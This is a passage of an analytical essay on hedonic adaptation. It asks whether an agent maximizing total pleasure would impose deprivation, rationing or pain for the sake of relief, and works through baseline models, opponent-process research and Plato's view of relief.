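# Whether maximizing total pleasure calls for deprivation, rationing and relief

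## What the question asks

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of good and bad circumstances to affect people's feelings less as they continue. People who move to a warmer house enjoy the change but hardly notice it some months later, and the distress of losing a comfort usually fades too. Since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, some philosophers and economists have judged actions by the sum of pleasure and pain they produce. Adaptation complicates that standard because, if much of what people enjoy is improvement, an agent trying to maximize pleasure may have a reason to make things worse first so that they can then improve.

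Suppose a planner controls one person's meals, warmth and company, and aims only to maximize the sum of that person's pleasure over time. Health, manners and the person's wishes matter only insofar as they affect that sum. At six, the person is perfectly comfortable but would like a sandwich. The planner has to decide whether to provide it or let them get hungry before dinner at eight.

There is some case for refusing pleasures, because people enjoy some things more when they have gone without them. In *The psychological basis of reductions in food desire during satiety* (Stevenson, Francis and colleagues, 2023), 48 students tasted the same snacks before and after a filling lunch, and their average liking fell from about 84 to about 64 on a 120-point scale. Temperature has a similar effect. Cabanac (1979), in *Sensory pleasure*, pointed out that a warm stimulus is pleasant to someone who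 is chilled and a cold one to someone who is overheated.

But hunger is unpleasant while it lasts. If it is unpleasant for two hours and dinner takes half an hour, each minute of dinner has to add more than four times as much pleasure as each minute of hunger takes away. The gain is only the difference between this dinner and the slightly less enjoyable one that would have followed the sandwich, and the pleasure of the sandwich must also be subtracted. The snack ratings don't show how large that difference is, because they compare students who were ready for lunch with students who had just eaten it. They are good evidence against serving dinner straight after lunch, but much weaker evidence for making somebody hungrier than usual.

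A cumulative-pleasure maximizer is an agent, like this planner, that chooses actions to make the sum of momentary pleasure over time as large as possible. It might be a carer, a government or an AI system. An induced low is a bad period that the maximizer brings about on purpose to raise later pleasure. The question is when, if ever, a maximizer would induce lows.

### A baseline that moves

The simplest model of adaptation needs two lines of arithmetic. Write x for the person's circumstances in some period, on any convenient scale, and b for their baseline, the level of circumstances that currently feels neutral. Momentary feeling, h, is the difference between them:

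h = x − b

The baseline then moves towards whatever the person has just had:

b(next) = b + α(x − b)

The adaptation rate α is the share of the gap between circumstances and baseline that closes each period. The baseline never moves if α is 0, and it matches the previous period's circumstances if α is 1. In *Hedonic Adaptation*, Frederick and Loewenstein (1999) trace the idea of a moving baseline to the psychologist Harry Helson, who in the 1940s treated the neutral level as an average of past levels. The rate α gives recent periods more weight than distant ones.

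Suppose α is 0.5 and the person has lived at a level of 10 for so long that it feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. The planner lowers the level to 6 for one period and then returns it to 10.

| Period | Circumstances, x | Baseline, b | Feeling, h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | +1 |

During the low, the baseline falls from 10 to 8, closing half the gap. When the old conditions return, they feel like +2, although they haven't changed. One period later the baseline has risen to 9, and the same conditions feel like only +1.

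That is a contrast effect, a change in how good something feels caused by what the person compares it with. Contrast also works against the planner, because an unusually good day makes later days feel worse. In Frederick and Loewenstein's example of one week, again with α at 0.5, five units of some good thing feel like +2 on Tuesday, after a long run of threes, but like −1 on Friday, because a twelve on Wednesday has raised the baseline.

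Some of what the rule omits bears on whether lows could raise total pleasure. Many experiences are pleasant without any favourable comparison. An average pizza still tastes good, and Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant, C, for this inherent pleasantness, so that feeling becomes C + (x − b). A planner who withholds such a pleasure loses C as well as x − b. *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* (2006), a review of research on well-being, makes the related point that the levels to which people's happiness returns are not neutral and that they differ from person to person.

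People can also get used to hardship in more than one way. A prisoner whose baseline has shifted finds a seven-foot cell bearable and would enjoy a nine-foot one more than he would have before. A prisoner who has become desensitized, and so responds less to everything, also finds the small cell bearable but would get little pleasure from the larger one. A planner who is counting on later enjoyment is therefore helped only by the shifted baseline.

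Expecting a change can shift a person's baseline before the change happens. Prisoners often find the last days of a sentence the hardest, presumably because they have begun to compare the cell with freedom. Some theories therefore tie feeling to prediction error, the difference between how well things turn out and how well the person expected them to. On such a theory, a hungry person gets less pleasure from a dinner they have been counting on than from one that arrives unexpectedly.

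Feeling also need not change in proportion to gains and losses. Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size, by a ratio λ. Diminishing sensitivity means that each further unit of gain or loss adds less feeling than the one before, with an exponent β below 1 setting the curvature. In *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?*, Baucells and Sarin (2007) set λ at 2.25 and β at 0.5, and explain λ by matching a $10 loss with a $22.50 gain. That match is right only if feeling is proportional to money. With their own exponent, the gain has to be about $51, because its square root must be 2.25 times the square root of 10. When a single large gain has to make up for a loss, diminishing sensitivity can therefore more than double the gain that loss aversion alone would require.

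### Deprivation, intermittency and relief

Discussions of whether pleasure needs its opposite tend to run three policies together, and the planner could adopt any of them without the others.

Deprivation pushes someone below their baseline. The planner turns the heating off for a week, the person's idea of a normal temperature drifts down, and an ordinary room then feels luxurious. The policy depends on this adaptation. In the model above, if α were 0, the return from 6 to 10 would only bring the feeling back to zero, and no later pleasure would make up for the week in the cold.

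Intermittency spaces pleasures out and involves no pain. Its usual basis is satiation, a temporary loss of enjoyment from recent consumption, which recovers with time. Someone who has heard a favourite record three times today will enjoy it more next week, and spends the days between feeling neutral or doing something else they like. Dinner is better than a second lunch mostly because a few hours have passed, and the person need not suffer during them. Baucells and Sarin class food, sleep and friendship as basic goods, to which people adapt little or not at all, so making someone miss meals probably won't lower their standards for food.

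A policy of relief means causing discomfort in order to end it. Relief is the pleasant feeling when something unpleasant stops, lessens or fails to happen. It can follow a few seconds of pain, which is too short for any baseline to shift much, and it doesn't require a treat afterwards. One explanation, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, is an opponent process, a slower reaction of opposite sign that dampens a feeling while it lasts. When pain ends, this reaction continues briefly on its own and is felt as relief. The formula h = x − b has no term for this reaction, so a finding about baselines cannot by itself settle whether causing discomfort for the sake of relief increases total pleasure.

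Everyday examples combine deprivation, rationing and relief. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, offer a long hike in cold weather as the way to appreciate a warm shower. The hiker has gone without warmth for hours, has perhaps grown used to the cold, and is glad that it has stopped. Any of these could explain why the shower feels wonderful, and a planner who wanted to repeat the effect with as little hardship as possible would need to know which did.

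### Felt pleasure, net and gross

The pleasure to be maximized is pleasure as the person feels it, added up over time. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) give each moment a hedonic value, above or below a neutral zero. Under their axioms, the total for a stretch of life is the sum of those values over time, and they suggest that a benevolent social planner might want to maximize it. Each moment's value must already include any effect of earlier events, so contrast and relief are counted once, when the person feels them. A wholly unpleasant stretch therefore never raises the total by itself, and inducing one can raise the total only if it makes later moments better.

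Memory is a poor guide to total pleasure or pain. In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues report, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds in one trial. Another trial added 30 seconds, during which the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more. A planner aiming to maximize remembered satisfaction would therefore have extended the pain. Relief was stronger after the shorter trial.

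Wanting is distinct from enjoyment, and deprivation affects it more. Among Stevenson's students, the desire to eat a snack fell from about 75 before lunch to 47 after it, a steeper drop than the one in liking. Woo, Lee and Lee (2023), in *Attentional bias for high-calorie food cues by the level of hunger*, describe wanting as the motivation to obtain a reward and liking as the pleasure of consuming it, and cite a theory that the two can occur separately in addiction and binge eating. *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation* found that isolation made people lonelier and keener to see others, and that going without food raised hunger and the desire for food almost twice as strongly. A planner who treated these ratings of desire as ratings of pleasure would withhold too much, because they don't show how much people enjoyed the company or the meal when it came.

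Maximizing felt pleasure could mean maximizing either of two sums. The net total is the sum of all momentary feeling, with pain counted as negative. The gross total counts only the pleasant moments. Over the three periods in the table, the net total is −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, compared with 0 for leaving the person alone (further periods would bring the sum up towards zero). The gross total is 3, also compared with 0, so the low is worthwhile only if the goal is to maximize the gross total.

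The gap can be much wider. Baucells and Sarin describe a consumer with 100 units to spend who wants the highest possible peak of pleasure. Spending everything in the last period gives a peak of 10. Spending 26 units five periods earlier, then nothing until a final 74, gives a peak of 12, because the early spending forms a habit and the empty periods turn it into craving. Working through their equations period by period gives about 10.7 units of displeasure over the four empty periods. The gross total therefore rises from 10 to about 17, while the net total falls from 10 to about 6.4. An agent that counted only the pleasant moments would ignore the displeasure.

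### A cap or a budget

The planner's answer depends just as much on whether a pleasure held back today is still available later. Sometimes consumption is capped in each period, so a pleasure refused is lost. If a friend is free for an hour this evening, refusing the visit does not add an hour to tomorrow's. In other cases the person has a fixed budget to spread over time, such as a box of chocolates, and whatever they do not eat today remains for later.

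Take someone whose baseline starts at 0, with α at 0.5 as before, and compare three plans.

| Plan | Consumption | Feeling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 2, 1 | 7 |
| Hold back 2, which are lost | 2, 4, 4 | 2, 3, 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Hold back 2, spend them at the end | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 3.5 | 8.5 |

In both cases, holding back keeps the baseline lower, which makes the later periods feel better. Under a cap of 4, that benefit is smaller than the 2 units lost. Under a budget of 12, nothing is lost, so restraint clearly increases total pleasure. Nobody in the table ever falls below neutral, so the example supports patience, but justifying pain would take a separate argument. People who argue informally that pleasure needs scarcity often assume a budget without saying so, when the good they have in mind (this evening's company, a warm room tonight) comes under a cap.

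### Four answers

One answer is that someone maximizing cumulative pleasure would bring about discomfort, because the relief and sharper enjoyment that follow outweigh it. A second is that lows cancel out, because the baseline falls during a bad period and rises again afterwards, and the good feeling as it rises only offsets the bad feeling as it fell. A third is to ration pleasures, with what Baucells and Sarin (2013), in *Determinants of Experienced Utility*, call recharge periods between them, and to keep actual lows rare and mild. The last is to leave the person's circumstances alone and change the baseline itself, so that ordinary conditions feel good without a worse time to compare them with.

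## The case that lows pay: relief and opponent processes

The idea that pleasure depends on pain is very old. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates, in prison on the day of his execution, rubs a leg just freed from its fetters and notices that pleasure has followed the pain. He finds it strange that a person doesn't feel both at the same time, yet anyone who pursues one usually gets the other as well, as if the two were joined at the head.

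Pietro Verri, a Milanese economist and philosopher, turned this kind of observation into a theory in the 1770s. He held that pleasure is only the rapid ending of pain. When someone enjoyed music without having suffered beforehand, he supposed they had been in a vague pain they couldn't name. Immanuel Kant agreed, writing in *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) that pain has to come before every enjoyment, and that one enjoyment can't directly follow another without some pain in between. He added that pains that fade slowly, as in a long convalescence, leave no lively pleasure because the change is too gradual to notice.

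Even if Verri and Kant were right, it wouldn't follow that anyone should cause pain. A pleasure might need an earlier pain and still be smaller than that pain, in which case a planner who added more of both would lower the total. Ordinary life also already includes plenty of hunger, cold and tiredness. Anyone who wants to justify inducing a low has to show that it adds more pleasure than pain.

A modern version of the view comes closer to that. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, the psychologist Bastian (2018) argues against the philosopher David Pearce, who wants technology to abolish suffering. Bastian points out that people get used to comfort, so life in a luxury resort would soon give little pleasure. Somebody who has adapted to a hot tub can get the first sensation back only by jumping into a cold pool. He thinks sharper contrasts give greater pleasure. Seeing friends is better after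 isolation, and a skydive probably adds more to a person's happiness than an evening of television, partly because falling is frightening.

Some of Bastian's evidence concerns how people remember events, and the cold-water trials showed that memory is a poor guide to what people felt at the time. He also describes two studies in which 167 students took either paracetamol or a placebo and then rated pictures. The students who took paracetamol rated both pleasant and unpleasant pictures less extremely. That is a reason not to dull all feeling with a drug, but it doesn't show that people need pain to feel pleasure, since nobody in the studies enjoyed a picture more because they had suffered first.

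The contrast argument is stronger, but Bastian doesn't say how unpleasant the cold pool is, how much better the hot tub feels afterwards or how long the improvement lasts.

### A reaction that outlasts the pain

Solomon and Corbit (1974), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Motivation*, describe a mechanism that makes it possible to compare those amounts. They begin with an imagined woman who finds a lump in her breast. She is terrified, then tense and frightened for some hours, until a doctor tells her it is only a blocked gland. She walks out elated, greeting strangers, and over the next few hours her mood falls back to about normal.

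In their model, an event such as a fright or an electric shock sets off a primary reaction, which rises quickly, varies with the strength of the event and stops almost as soon as the event does. The primary reaction sets off the opponent process, which starts late and builds up and fades slowly. At any moment, the person feels the difference between the two.

A painful event therefore feels worst near the start, before the opponent process has built up. The pain then eases to a steady level even though its cause hasn't changed. When the cause goes away, only the opponent process is left, and the person feels it as relief until it fades.

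Solomon and Corbit also assume that the opponent process strengthens with use and weakens with disuse, while the primary reaction stays much the same. After many exposures the opponent process starts sooner, grows stronger and lasts longer, so the event hurts less and the relief afterwards is greater. The table shows the difference for a ten-minute pain, using invented figures averaged per minute.

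| Minutes | Primary reaction | Opponent, first exposure | Feeling, first exposure | Opponent, after many | Feeling, after many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | −10 | +2 | −8 | +6 | −4 |
| 6–10 | −10 | +4 | −6 | +8 | −2 |
| 11–15 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +6 | +6 |
| 16–20 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 21–25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Total over 25 minutes | −100 | +50 | −50 | +120 | +20 |

The pattern reverses for pleasures. The first injections of an opiate bring a rush of pleasure and then a mild, fairly short craving. After weeks of regular use, the rush is gone, the drug only makes the user feel normal, and the craving is intense and may last for months. Solomon and Corbit think love works similarly. The early excitement settles into contentment, but a separation that would once have caused some loneliness now causes grief.

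This mechanism differs from the contrast effect in Bastian's argument. Solomon and Corbit argue that relief grows with repeated exposure as the pain weakens. The dogs in their main example became less distressed by shocks over several days, and livelier when the shocks stopped. If relief came only from contrast with the pain just before it, relief should be greatest after the first few exposures, when the pain is worst.

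### When a pain pays for itself

Write k for the size of the opponent's total over a whole episode, divided by the size of the primary reaction's total. An opponent with a k of 0.5 gives back half of what the primary reaction takes away. The net total for the episode is then

net total = (1 − k) × total of the primary reaction

A primary reaction of −10 for 10 minutes totals −100. If k is 0.5, as on the first exposure in the table, the episode sums to −50. If k is 1.2, as after many exposures, it sums to +20. The episode produces a net gain only when k is above 1. Nobody can observe the primary reaction separately, but people could report whether their total relief afterwards exceeds the total pain they felt during the event, which is equivalent to k being above 1. In the table, relief totals 20 against 70 of felt pain on the first exposure, and 50 against 30 after many.

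The opponent process also reduces pain while the event lasts. The felt pain of 30 already reflects this 40-unit reduction, so a planner who credited the later episodes with their 50 units of relief and then added the reduction as a separate benefit would count it twice.

A simple version of the model shows how demanding the condition is. Suppose the opponent moves towards some multiple, g, of the current primary reaction, and closes the same share of the gap each minute whether it is rising or falling. Its total over the episode is then g times the primary reaction's total, so k equals g. But if the pain lasted long enough, the opponent would also reach g times the primary reaction, so with g above 1 the person would start to enjoy the pain before it ended.

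Solomon and Corbit accept that something like this may happen in some cases after many repetitions. Otherwise, relief can make up for a pain only if the opponent process dies away more slowly than it builds up, as in the later exposures in the table. If a pain stays painful throughout, whether relief makes up for it therefore depends largely on how long the relief lasts.

Strengthening the opponent process also involves losses. Suppose that k starts at 0.5, rises by 0.1 with each ten-minute episode and levels off at 1.2. The first five episodes lose 150 units in total, the sixth breaks even, and the planner doesn't recover the loss until the fourteenth. If k levelled off at 0.9, every episode would lose units, and practice would only reduce the losses. The planner also can't build up the opponent process once and then stop, because it weakens with disuse.

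### Parachutists, sauna bathers and dogs

The best-known evidence that later pleasure can outweigh repeated pains comes from Solomon's 1980 article *The Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation*, which opens with Socrates' remark about his leg. Solomon compared how people feel before, during and after an unpleasant experience, both the first few times and once they are used to it.

| Experience | During, at first | After, at first | During, with practice | After, with practice |
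|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military parachute jump | terror | relief | thrill | exhilaration |
| Sauna | pain, burning | relief | hot, exciting | exhilaration |

Novice parachutists look stunned when they land, then begin to chatter and smile after a few minutes. Solomon wrote that this after-reaction lasted about 10 minutes. Experienced jumpers leap about, shout and talk a great deal, often for two or three hours, and one sport parachutist told Solomon that his high lasted eight hours. Solomon also wrote that practised sauna bathers have a feeling of well-being for one or two hours.

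Solomon reported no ratings of how much better than usual people felt afterward, so the net effect on pleasure can't be calculated from his account. Given these durations, a small improvement would be enough. Fifteen minutes in the sauna at −4 a minute comes to −60 units, and an hour and a half at an average of only +1 a minute would more than offset that. His account of the parachutists relies on conversation and on observations by the psychologist Seymour Epstein, which included photographs of faces and recordings of bodily arousal. He cited no study for the sauna.

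The change with practice could also have other explanations. Experienced jumpers have learned that the parachute opens, and they have become good at something difficult. Either could reduce the terror and add to the elation without any opponent process growing stronger. People who get nothing out of jumping or saunas also tend to give them up, so those who continue may have been more likely to enjoy them from the start.

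The descriptions are also hard to cite in favour of induced lows. By the time the sauna reliably produces exhilaration, the bather finds it hot and exciting, and the veteran jumper finds the fall thrilling, so neither is going through much of a low any more. The real lows came in the first few sessions, when the reward was brief relief, and Solomon and Corbit accept that people need something else, such as pressure from friends, to get through those sessions.

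The measurements from dogs are better. When the dogs first received ten-second shocks, their heart rates rose, in some cases by 150 beats a minute. Within five seconds of the shock ending, the rate fell below its resting level, often by 20 to 30 beats, and took up to a minute to recover. After several sessions the shocks hardly raised the heart rate, but the drop afterwards was sometimes more than 50 beats and lasted two to five minutes. At first the dogs screeched during the shocks and crept about warily when released. Later they whined during the shocks and then rushed around wagging their tails, in what the experimenters called "a fit of joy".

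These results would imply a k far above 1 for the experienced dogs if a slow heart were a measure of pleasure, but it isn't. Nobody knows how much pleasure, if any, a dog feels when its heart beats 50 times a minute below its resting rate. The recordings are much better evidence for the shape of the curve, and for how it changes with repetition, than for a comparison of totals.

An experiment that Solomon described in 1980 is good evidence that the after-effect of a shock grows with repetition. Bruce Overmier and colleagues gave dogs 300 shocks and sounded a signal just after some of them ended. When the signal had followed the last 40 shocks, it later reduced the dogs' efforts to avoid further shocks by about 40 percent. When it had followed the first 40, their efforts slightly increased. The end of a shock had apparently become more calming after 260 shocks. But an animal may be calm because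 it is less afraid, and Solomon and Corbit had earlier conceded that a drop in avoidance doesn't by itself prove that the animal feels anything pleasant.

Solomon also proposed a more direct test. If the opponent process to pain consists of endorphins, the body's own opiate-like substances, an injection of naloxone, which blocks them, should immediately end an experienced bather's exhilaration and make the sauna painful again. He reported no results from such a test. In published studies, naloxone had not changed how much pain people felt from cold water. Solomon replied that it would change the pain only in people who were thoroughly used to the cold.

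He wrote that the theory had predicted the outcomes of experiments "almost too well", and he worried that perhaps it explained too much. That worry is partly justified. Solomon and Corbit say that some feelings have strong opponents, some have weak ones and some have none, but they give no way of telling in advance which will be which, so the theory can be made to fit most patterns of pleasure and pain after the fact. Neither paper estimates whether any pain's relief outweighs the pain, so k could still exceed 1. Laboratory measurements of relief are more likely to settle the question than stories about parachutists.

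### Space the pleasures, repeat the pains

Solomon called his account "a puritan's theory", and its practical consequence is austere. An opponent process reduces the value of a pleasure and increases the value of a pain. Someone who accepted the theory and wanted to maximize cumulative pleasure would therefore space pleasures widely, to keep their opponents weak, and repeat pains at short intervals, to make their opponents strong.

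The spacing rule has some experimental support. Newly hatched ducklings become attached to a moving object as if it were their mother, and they give distress calls when it disappears. Mark Starr, working in Solomon's laboratory, showed groups of ducklings such an object 12 times, for 30 seconds each time. With one-minute gaps between showings, the distress grew until the ducklings were calling for about three quarters of the minute after each removal. It grew less with two-minute gaps and not at all with five-minute gaps.

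Solomon concluded that every opponent process has a critical decay duration, the time it takes to return to its original strength. The process grows stronger if the event recurs within that time, but not if it recurs later. For the ducklings, the critical duration was between two and five minutes. It was longer when the object also honked, which suggests that more intense pleasures need longer gaps between them.

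Another group of Starr's ducklings saw the object for six minutes without a break and then called as much as those that had seen it 12 times at one-minute intervals. It therefore isn't enough for a planner to limit the number of treats, because one long treat can have the same effect as many short ones close together. *Recent Experiments Testing an Opponent-Process Theory of Acquired Motivation* (Solomon, 1980) reports a similar critical time in hungry rats. Rats fed one small pellet at a time began to drink excessively between pellets, which Solomon put down to a craving for the taste. Gaps of more than about 200 seconds prevented the excessive drinking.

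Spacing treats out can raise total pleasure even when the skipped ones are lost for good. Suppose each treat produces a primary reaction worth 10. Ten treats so close together that k is 0.8 yield a net total of 20, while five spaced widely enough to keep k at 0.3 yield 35. The argument holds even if k never exceeds 1, and it doesn't involve hurting anybody.

The rule for pains has less evidence behind it. Starr worked with something the ducklings liked, and Solomon could say only that the same measurements ought to be possible for heat, cold or shocks. The dogs' responses suggest that repeated shocks strengthen an opponent, but they don't show what interval would work best or whether the relief would ever exceed the pain. Solomon and Corbit also suggest that nausea may have no opponent, in which case k is 0 and the planner recovers nothing by causing it. Some pleasures of art may have no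 opponent either. If so, a maximizer could offer them as often as the person liked without strengthening any craving.

How a pain ends matters only to a maximizer that counts pleasant moments without subtracting painful ones. Solomon and Corbit compare an opponent to the green afterimage that follows a red light, which does not appear if the red fades slowly enough. A pain that tapers off slowly would likewise leave little noticeable relief, much as Kant thought. In the simple version of the model, the opponent still returns k times the primary reaction, but it does so by softening the last part of the pain, so the net total is the same as after an abrupt ending. The abrupt ending produces a higher gross total, which would give a maximizer that counted only pleasant moments a reason to let pain continue at full strength and then cut it off.

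Strong opponent processes may also harm the body. Solomon and Corbit compare them to immune defences, which use up physical resources, and expect long and frequent use to cause illness. Solomon cited an experiment in which rats that faced shocks whichever way they moved for six hours, then had two hours of safety, averaged more than nine stomach lesions. Rats that faced the shocks for eight hours without rest averaged just over three. If Solomon was right to blame the opponent process, part of the damage happened during the relief, and a planner would have to subtract any pain the lesions caused later.

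Solomon and Corbit also thought it might be possible to trigger an opponent process directly, by stimulating the brain electrically or with drugs, or to teach someone to feel it in response to a signal. A planner who could do either would not need the pain, which is one reason some people prefer to change the baseline.

### Whether relief is only a return to neutral

All of this assumes that relief is a pleasure. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates denies this. He argues that between pleasure and pain there is a state of calm that is neither. Sick people say that nothing is sweeter than health, although they hadn't noticed this before they fell ill, and people in severe pain say that nothing could be more pleasant than for it to stop. According to Socrates, they are looking forward to calm, which only seems pleasant next to pain. He compares them to someone carried from the bottom of a place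 to the middle, who believes they have reached the top because they have never seen it.

If relief has no value, inducing lows can't raise total pleasure through relief. The later episodes in the table would count as −30, the pain felt during the event, and the extra 50 units would be an illusion. The opponent process would still be useful for making pain milder, but that is no reason to cause pain.

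One reply is that a planner who sums pleasure as people feel it has no grounds to overrule them. If the minutes after a pain feel good, they count as good in the sum, whatever the explanation. Most philosophers would go further and say that anyone who believes they are feeling pleasure must be feeling it. Erginel notes in *Plato on the Psychology of Pleasure and Pain* that this view is widely shared, but defends Plato's claim that people can be mistaken.

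Plato's objection is also narrower than it first appears. On Erginel's reading, Plato distinguishes the calm after a pain ends from the process of relieving it. Being full is neutral, but eating when hungry is a real pleasure. He considers it inferior because some hunger remains while the person eats, so pleasure and pain are mixed. A maximizer can accept this and subtract the remaining hunger from the pleasure of eating, minute by minute. Some releases from pain would still add to the total.

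The opponent-process model offers another answer, which experiments can check. In all of Solomon and Corbit's examples, feeling passed neutral and moved some way in the other direction before returning. If relief were only calm, a person just out of pain should feel and behave like someone at rest. The parachutists who shouted and leapt about for hours were plainly not at rest, even if part of their mood had other causes. A planner could ask people to rate how they feel before and after the pain, and count relief as a pleasure only to the extent that they felt better after it than before.

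That comparison preserves what is right in Plato's argument. Somebody whose toothache has just stopped may call the next hour wonderful and mean only that it is much better than the last one. A planner who recorded that answer as a high positive score would overestimate the pleasure gained by causing toothache, and the error would probably be larger after worse pain.

Plato gives smell as an example of a pleasure that doesn't depend on pain. A fragrance can be intensely pleasant to someone who wasn't suffering beforehand, and no pain follows when it fades. Verri would have had to suppose that the fragrance relieved a pain the person never noticed, and there is little reason to believe in such a pain. If pleasures like this exist, not all enjoyment requires pain. A maximizer deciding whether to induce a low then has to compare the relief it would bring with the pleasure the person could have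 had in the meantime from fragrance, music or company.

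## The case that lows cancel out: moving baselines and prediction errors

Solomon and Corbit's theory leaves open whether relief outweighs the pain before it, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured. In the simplest form of an older theory, recovering from a low restores exactly as much pleasure as the low removed, so a planner gains nothing by inducing a low.

### From colour vision to the hedonic treadmill

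Helson first used the idea of a moving neutral level to explain how people see colours. *Harry Helson's Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* (Edwards, 2018) traces how the idea spread into psychology and eventually economics.

Helson called this the adaptation level and argued that other kinds of experience work the same way. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, give the example of lifting, where an object feels light to someone used to heavier ones.

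Helson's average was a geometric mean, which treats equal ratios as equal distances. For someone who has lifted 1 kg and 100 kg equally often, it comes to 10 kg, because 10 is ten times 1 and a tenth of 100. The light weight is then 9 kg below neutral and the heavy one is 90 kg above it. So if pleasure and pain balance on his theory, they balance in ratios, and halving someone's income would hurt as much as doubling it would please them. The sums that follow still work if x stands for the logarithm of the person's circumstances.

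In *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, Brickman and Campbell (1971) applied the theory to pleasure. If an experience is pleasant when it is better than the average of a person's past and unpleasant when it is worse, pleasure and pain should balance, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Every improvement also raises the average, so people keep needing new improvements to stay satisfied. Brickman and Campbell called this the hedonic treadmill.

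On the treadmill theory, social planners can do little to make people lastingly happier, since people will adapt to whatever a policy achieves. Luhmann and Intelisano report that Brickman and Campbell's advice was about how people judge their lives. A person could get off the treadmill by "abandoning all evaluative judgments". Failing that, a low standard of comparison helps. Brickman and Campbell concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood" and who remembers it from time to time.

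An unhappy childhood imposed as a policy would be an induced low lasting for years, and it isn't obvious that the pleasure and pain would balance. Deviations from the average of a whole life sum to zero, but nobody can compare today's lunch with meals they haven't eaten yet. A real baseline follows past experience and lags behind it, so we would need to prove that deviations from it also sum to zero.

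### Adding up a moving baseline

In the simple model, the baseline moves each period by α times the current feeling. Turned round, that gives the feeling in terms of the baseline:

h = (b(next) − b) / α

Each period's feeling is therefore the step the baseline takes in that period, divided by α. Over several periods, the baseline at the end of one is the baseline at the start of the next, so it enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus. Everything in between cancels, and only the two ends remain:

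total feeling = (final baseline − starting baseline) / α

This is a telescoping sum. In the earlier example, where the planner lowered conditions from 10 to 6 for one period, the baseline was 9.5 after the third period. The formula gives (9.5 − 10)/0.5 = −1, which matches the net total in the table. If conditions stay at 10, the baseline approaches 10 and the total approaches zero.

Starting small so that things can keep getting better does not increase total pleasure. If a person's baseline is 0 and the planner raises their circumstances to 10 at once, they feel +10, then +5, then +2.5 and so on, which adds up to 20. If the planner instead raises their circumstances to 10 by one unit a period, the pleasure is milder and lasts longer, but it also adds up to 20.

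Brickman and Campbell's unhappy childhood doesn't raise the total either. Take two people with a starting baseline of 10 and α at 0.5. One lives at 10 throughout and feels neutral. The other spends childhood at 6, which feels like −4, −2, −1 and so on, or −8 in all, and then lives at 10 as an adult, which feels like +4, +2, +1 and so on, or +8 in all. The second person is the happier adult, but both lives have a total of zero. The formula doesn't cover the effect of remembering bad times, which lowers the baseline without a new low, because it assumes that only circumstances move the baseline.

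Brickman and Campbell also thought that people compare themselves with others, so a planner might consider making one member of a group worse off to please the rest. Suppose ten workers care only about how their pay compares with the group's average. If the planner cuts one worker's pay by £100, the average falls by £10. Relative to the average, that worker loses £90 and the other nine gain £10 each, so the changes cancel again. If the workers also care about what their pay can buy, the group as a whole loses.

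A total of zero gives the planner no reason to induce or avoid a low. A steady life and a life of large swings score the same, provided both begin and end at the same baseline. Any small effect that the model leaves out could therefore decide whether lows are worthwhile. They would be worthwhile if an opponent process added a little extra relief, but a net loss if the person lost some inherent pleasantness whenever the planner withheld something.

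There is good evidence for one such effect, incomplete adaptation. Luhmann and Intelisano describe how long-term studies of widowhood, divorce and unemployment in the 2000s undermined the belief that people adapt to everything. Most people's well-being is fairly stable, but lasting changes do happen. Suppose a person's baseline moves towards only 80 percent of the level of their circumstances. A one-period low of 4 units then adds only 3.2 units of later pleasure, a net loss of 0.8. The long-term studies measured life satisfaction more than momentary feelings, so the true shortfall for a day's hunger or cold may be quite different.

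Cancellation also requires that the baseline fall as readily as it rises, and that feeling be proportional to the gap between an event and the baseline. If people judge an event partly by how it ranks among earlier ones, a life with many highs and few lows can have a positive total of pleasure.

### Why deprivation loses under a cap

A low comes before the pleasure it produces, so a planner who gives later periods less weight should oppose lows even in the simple model.

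Let δ be the discount factor, the weight of each period relative to the one before it. An extra unit of consumption adds 1 to feeling at once. It also raises the next period's baseline by α, and a share 1 − α of that rise survives into each period after that. Taking all the later disappointments away from the initial pleasure gives the unit's value:

1 − αδ − α(1 − α)δ² − α(1 − α)²δ³ − … = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + αδ)

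With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, the value is 0.05/0.525, or about 0.095. Later disappointment cancels more than 90 percent of the pleasure, but the remainder is positive for any δ below 1. Withholding 4 units for one period therefore loses about 0.4. If consumption is capped in each period, the planner does best by always providing the maximum, with no periods of deprivation.

A planner who maximizes total pleasure has no reason to prefer pleasure merely because it comes sooner. The planner may still need a discount factor, δ, because the person might die or move out of the planner's reach before the later pleasure comes. A 5 percent chance of this each period has the same effect as setting δ to 0.95.

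The conclusion also holds without discounting if the planner adds up pleasure only until a fixed date. A unit provided with n periods left contributes (1 − α)ⁿ to the total, which is small when n is large but never negative.

### Saving everything for the last day

A fixed budget can reverse this result. With α at 0.5, a unit is worth 1 in the last period, a half in the period before, a quarter in the one before that, and so on. A planner who can move units between periods should therefore move them all to the last period.

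Suppose the planner has 100 units to spend over ten periods on someone whose baseline starts at 10. The table compares spending 10 units a period with saving all 100 for the tenth, with figures rounded to the nearest whole number. From the eleventh period on, the person gets 10 units a period under either plan.

| Plan | Feeling, periods 1–9 | Feeling, period 10 | Ten-period total | Feeling afterwards | Overall |
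|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units a period | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 units at the end | −20 | +100 | +80 | −80 | 0 |

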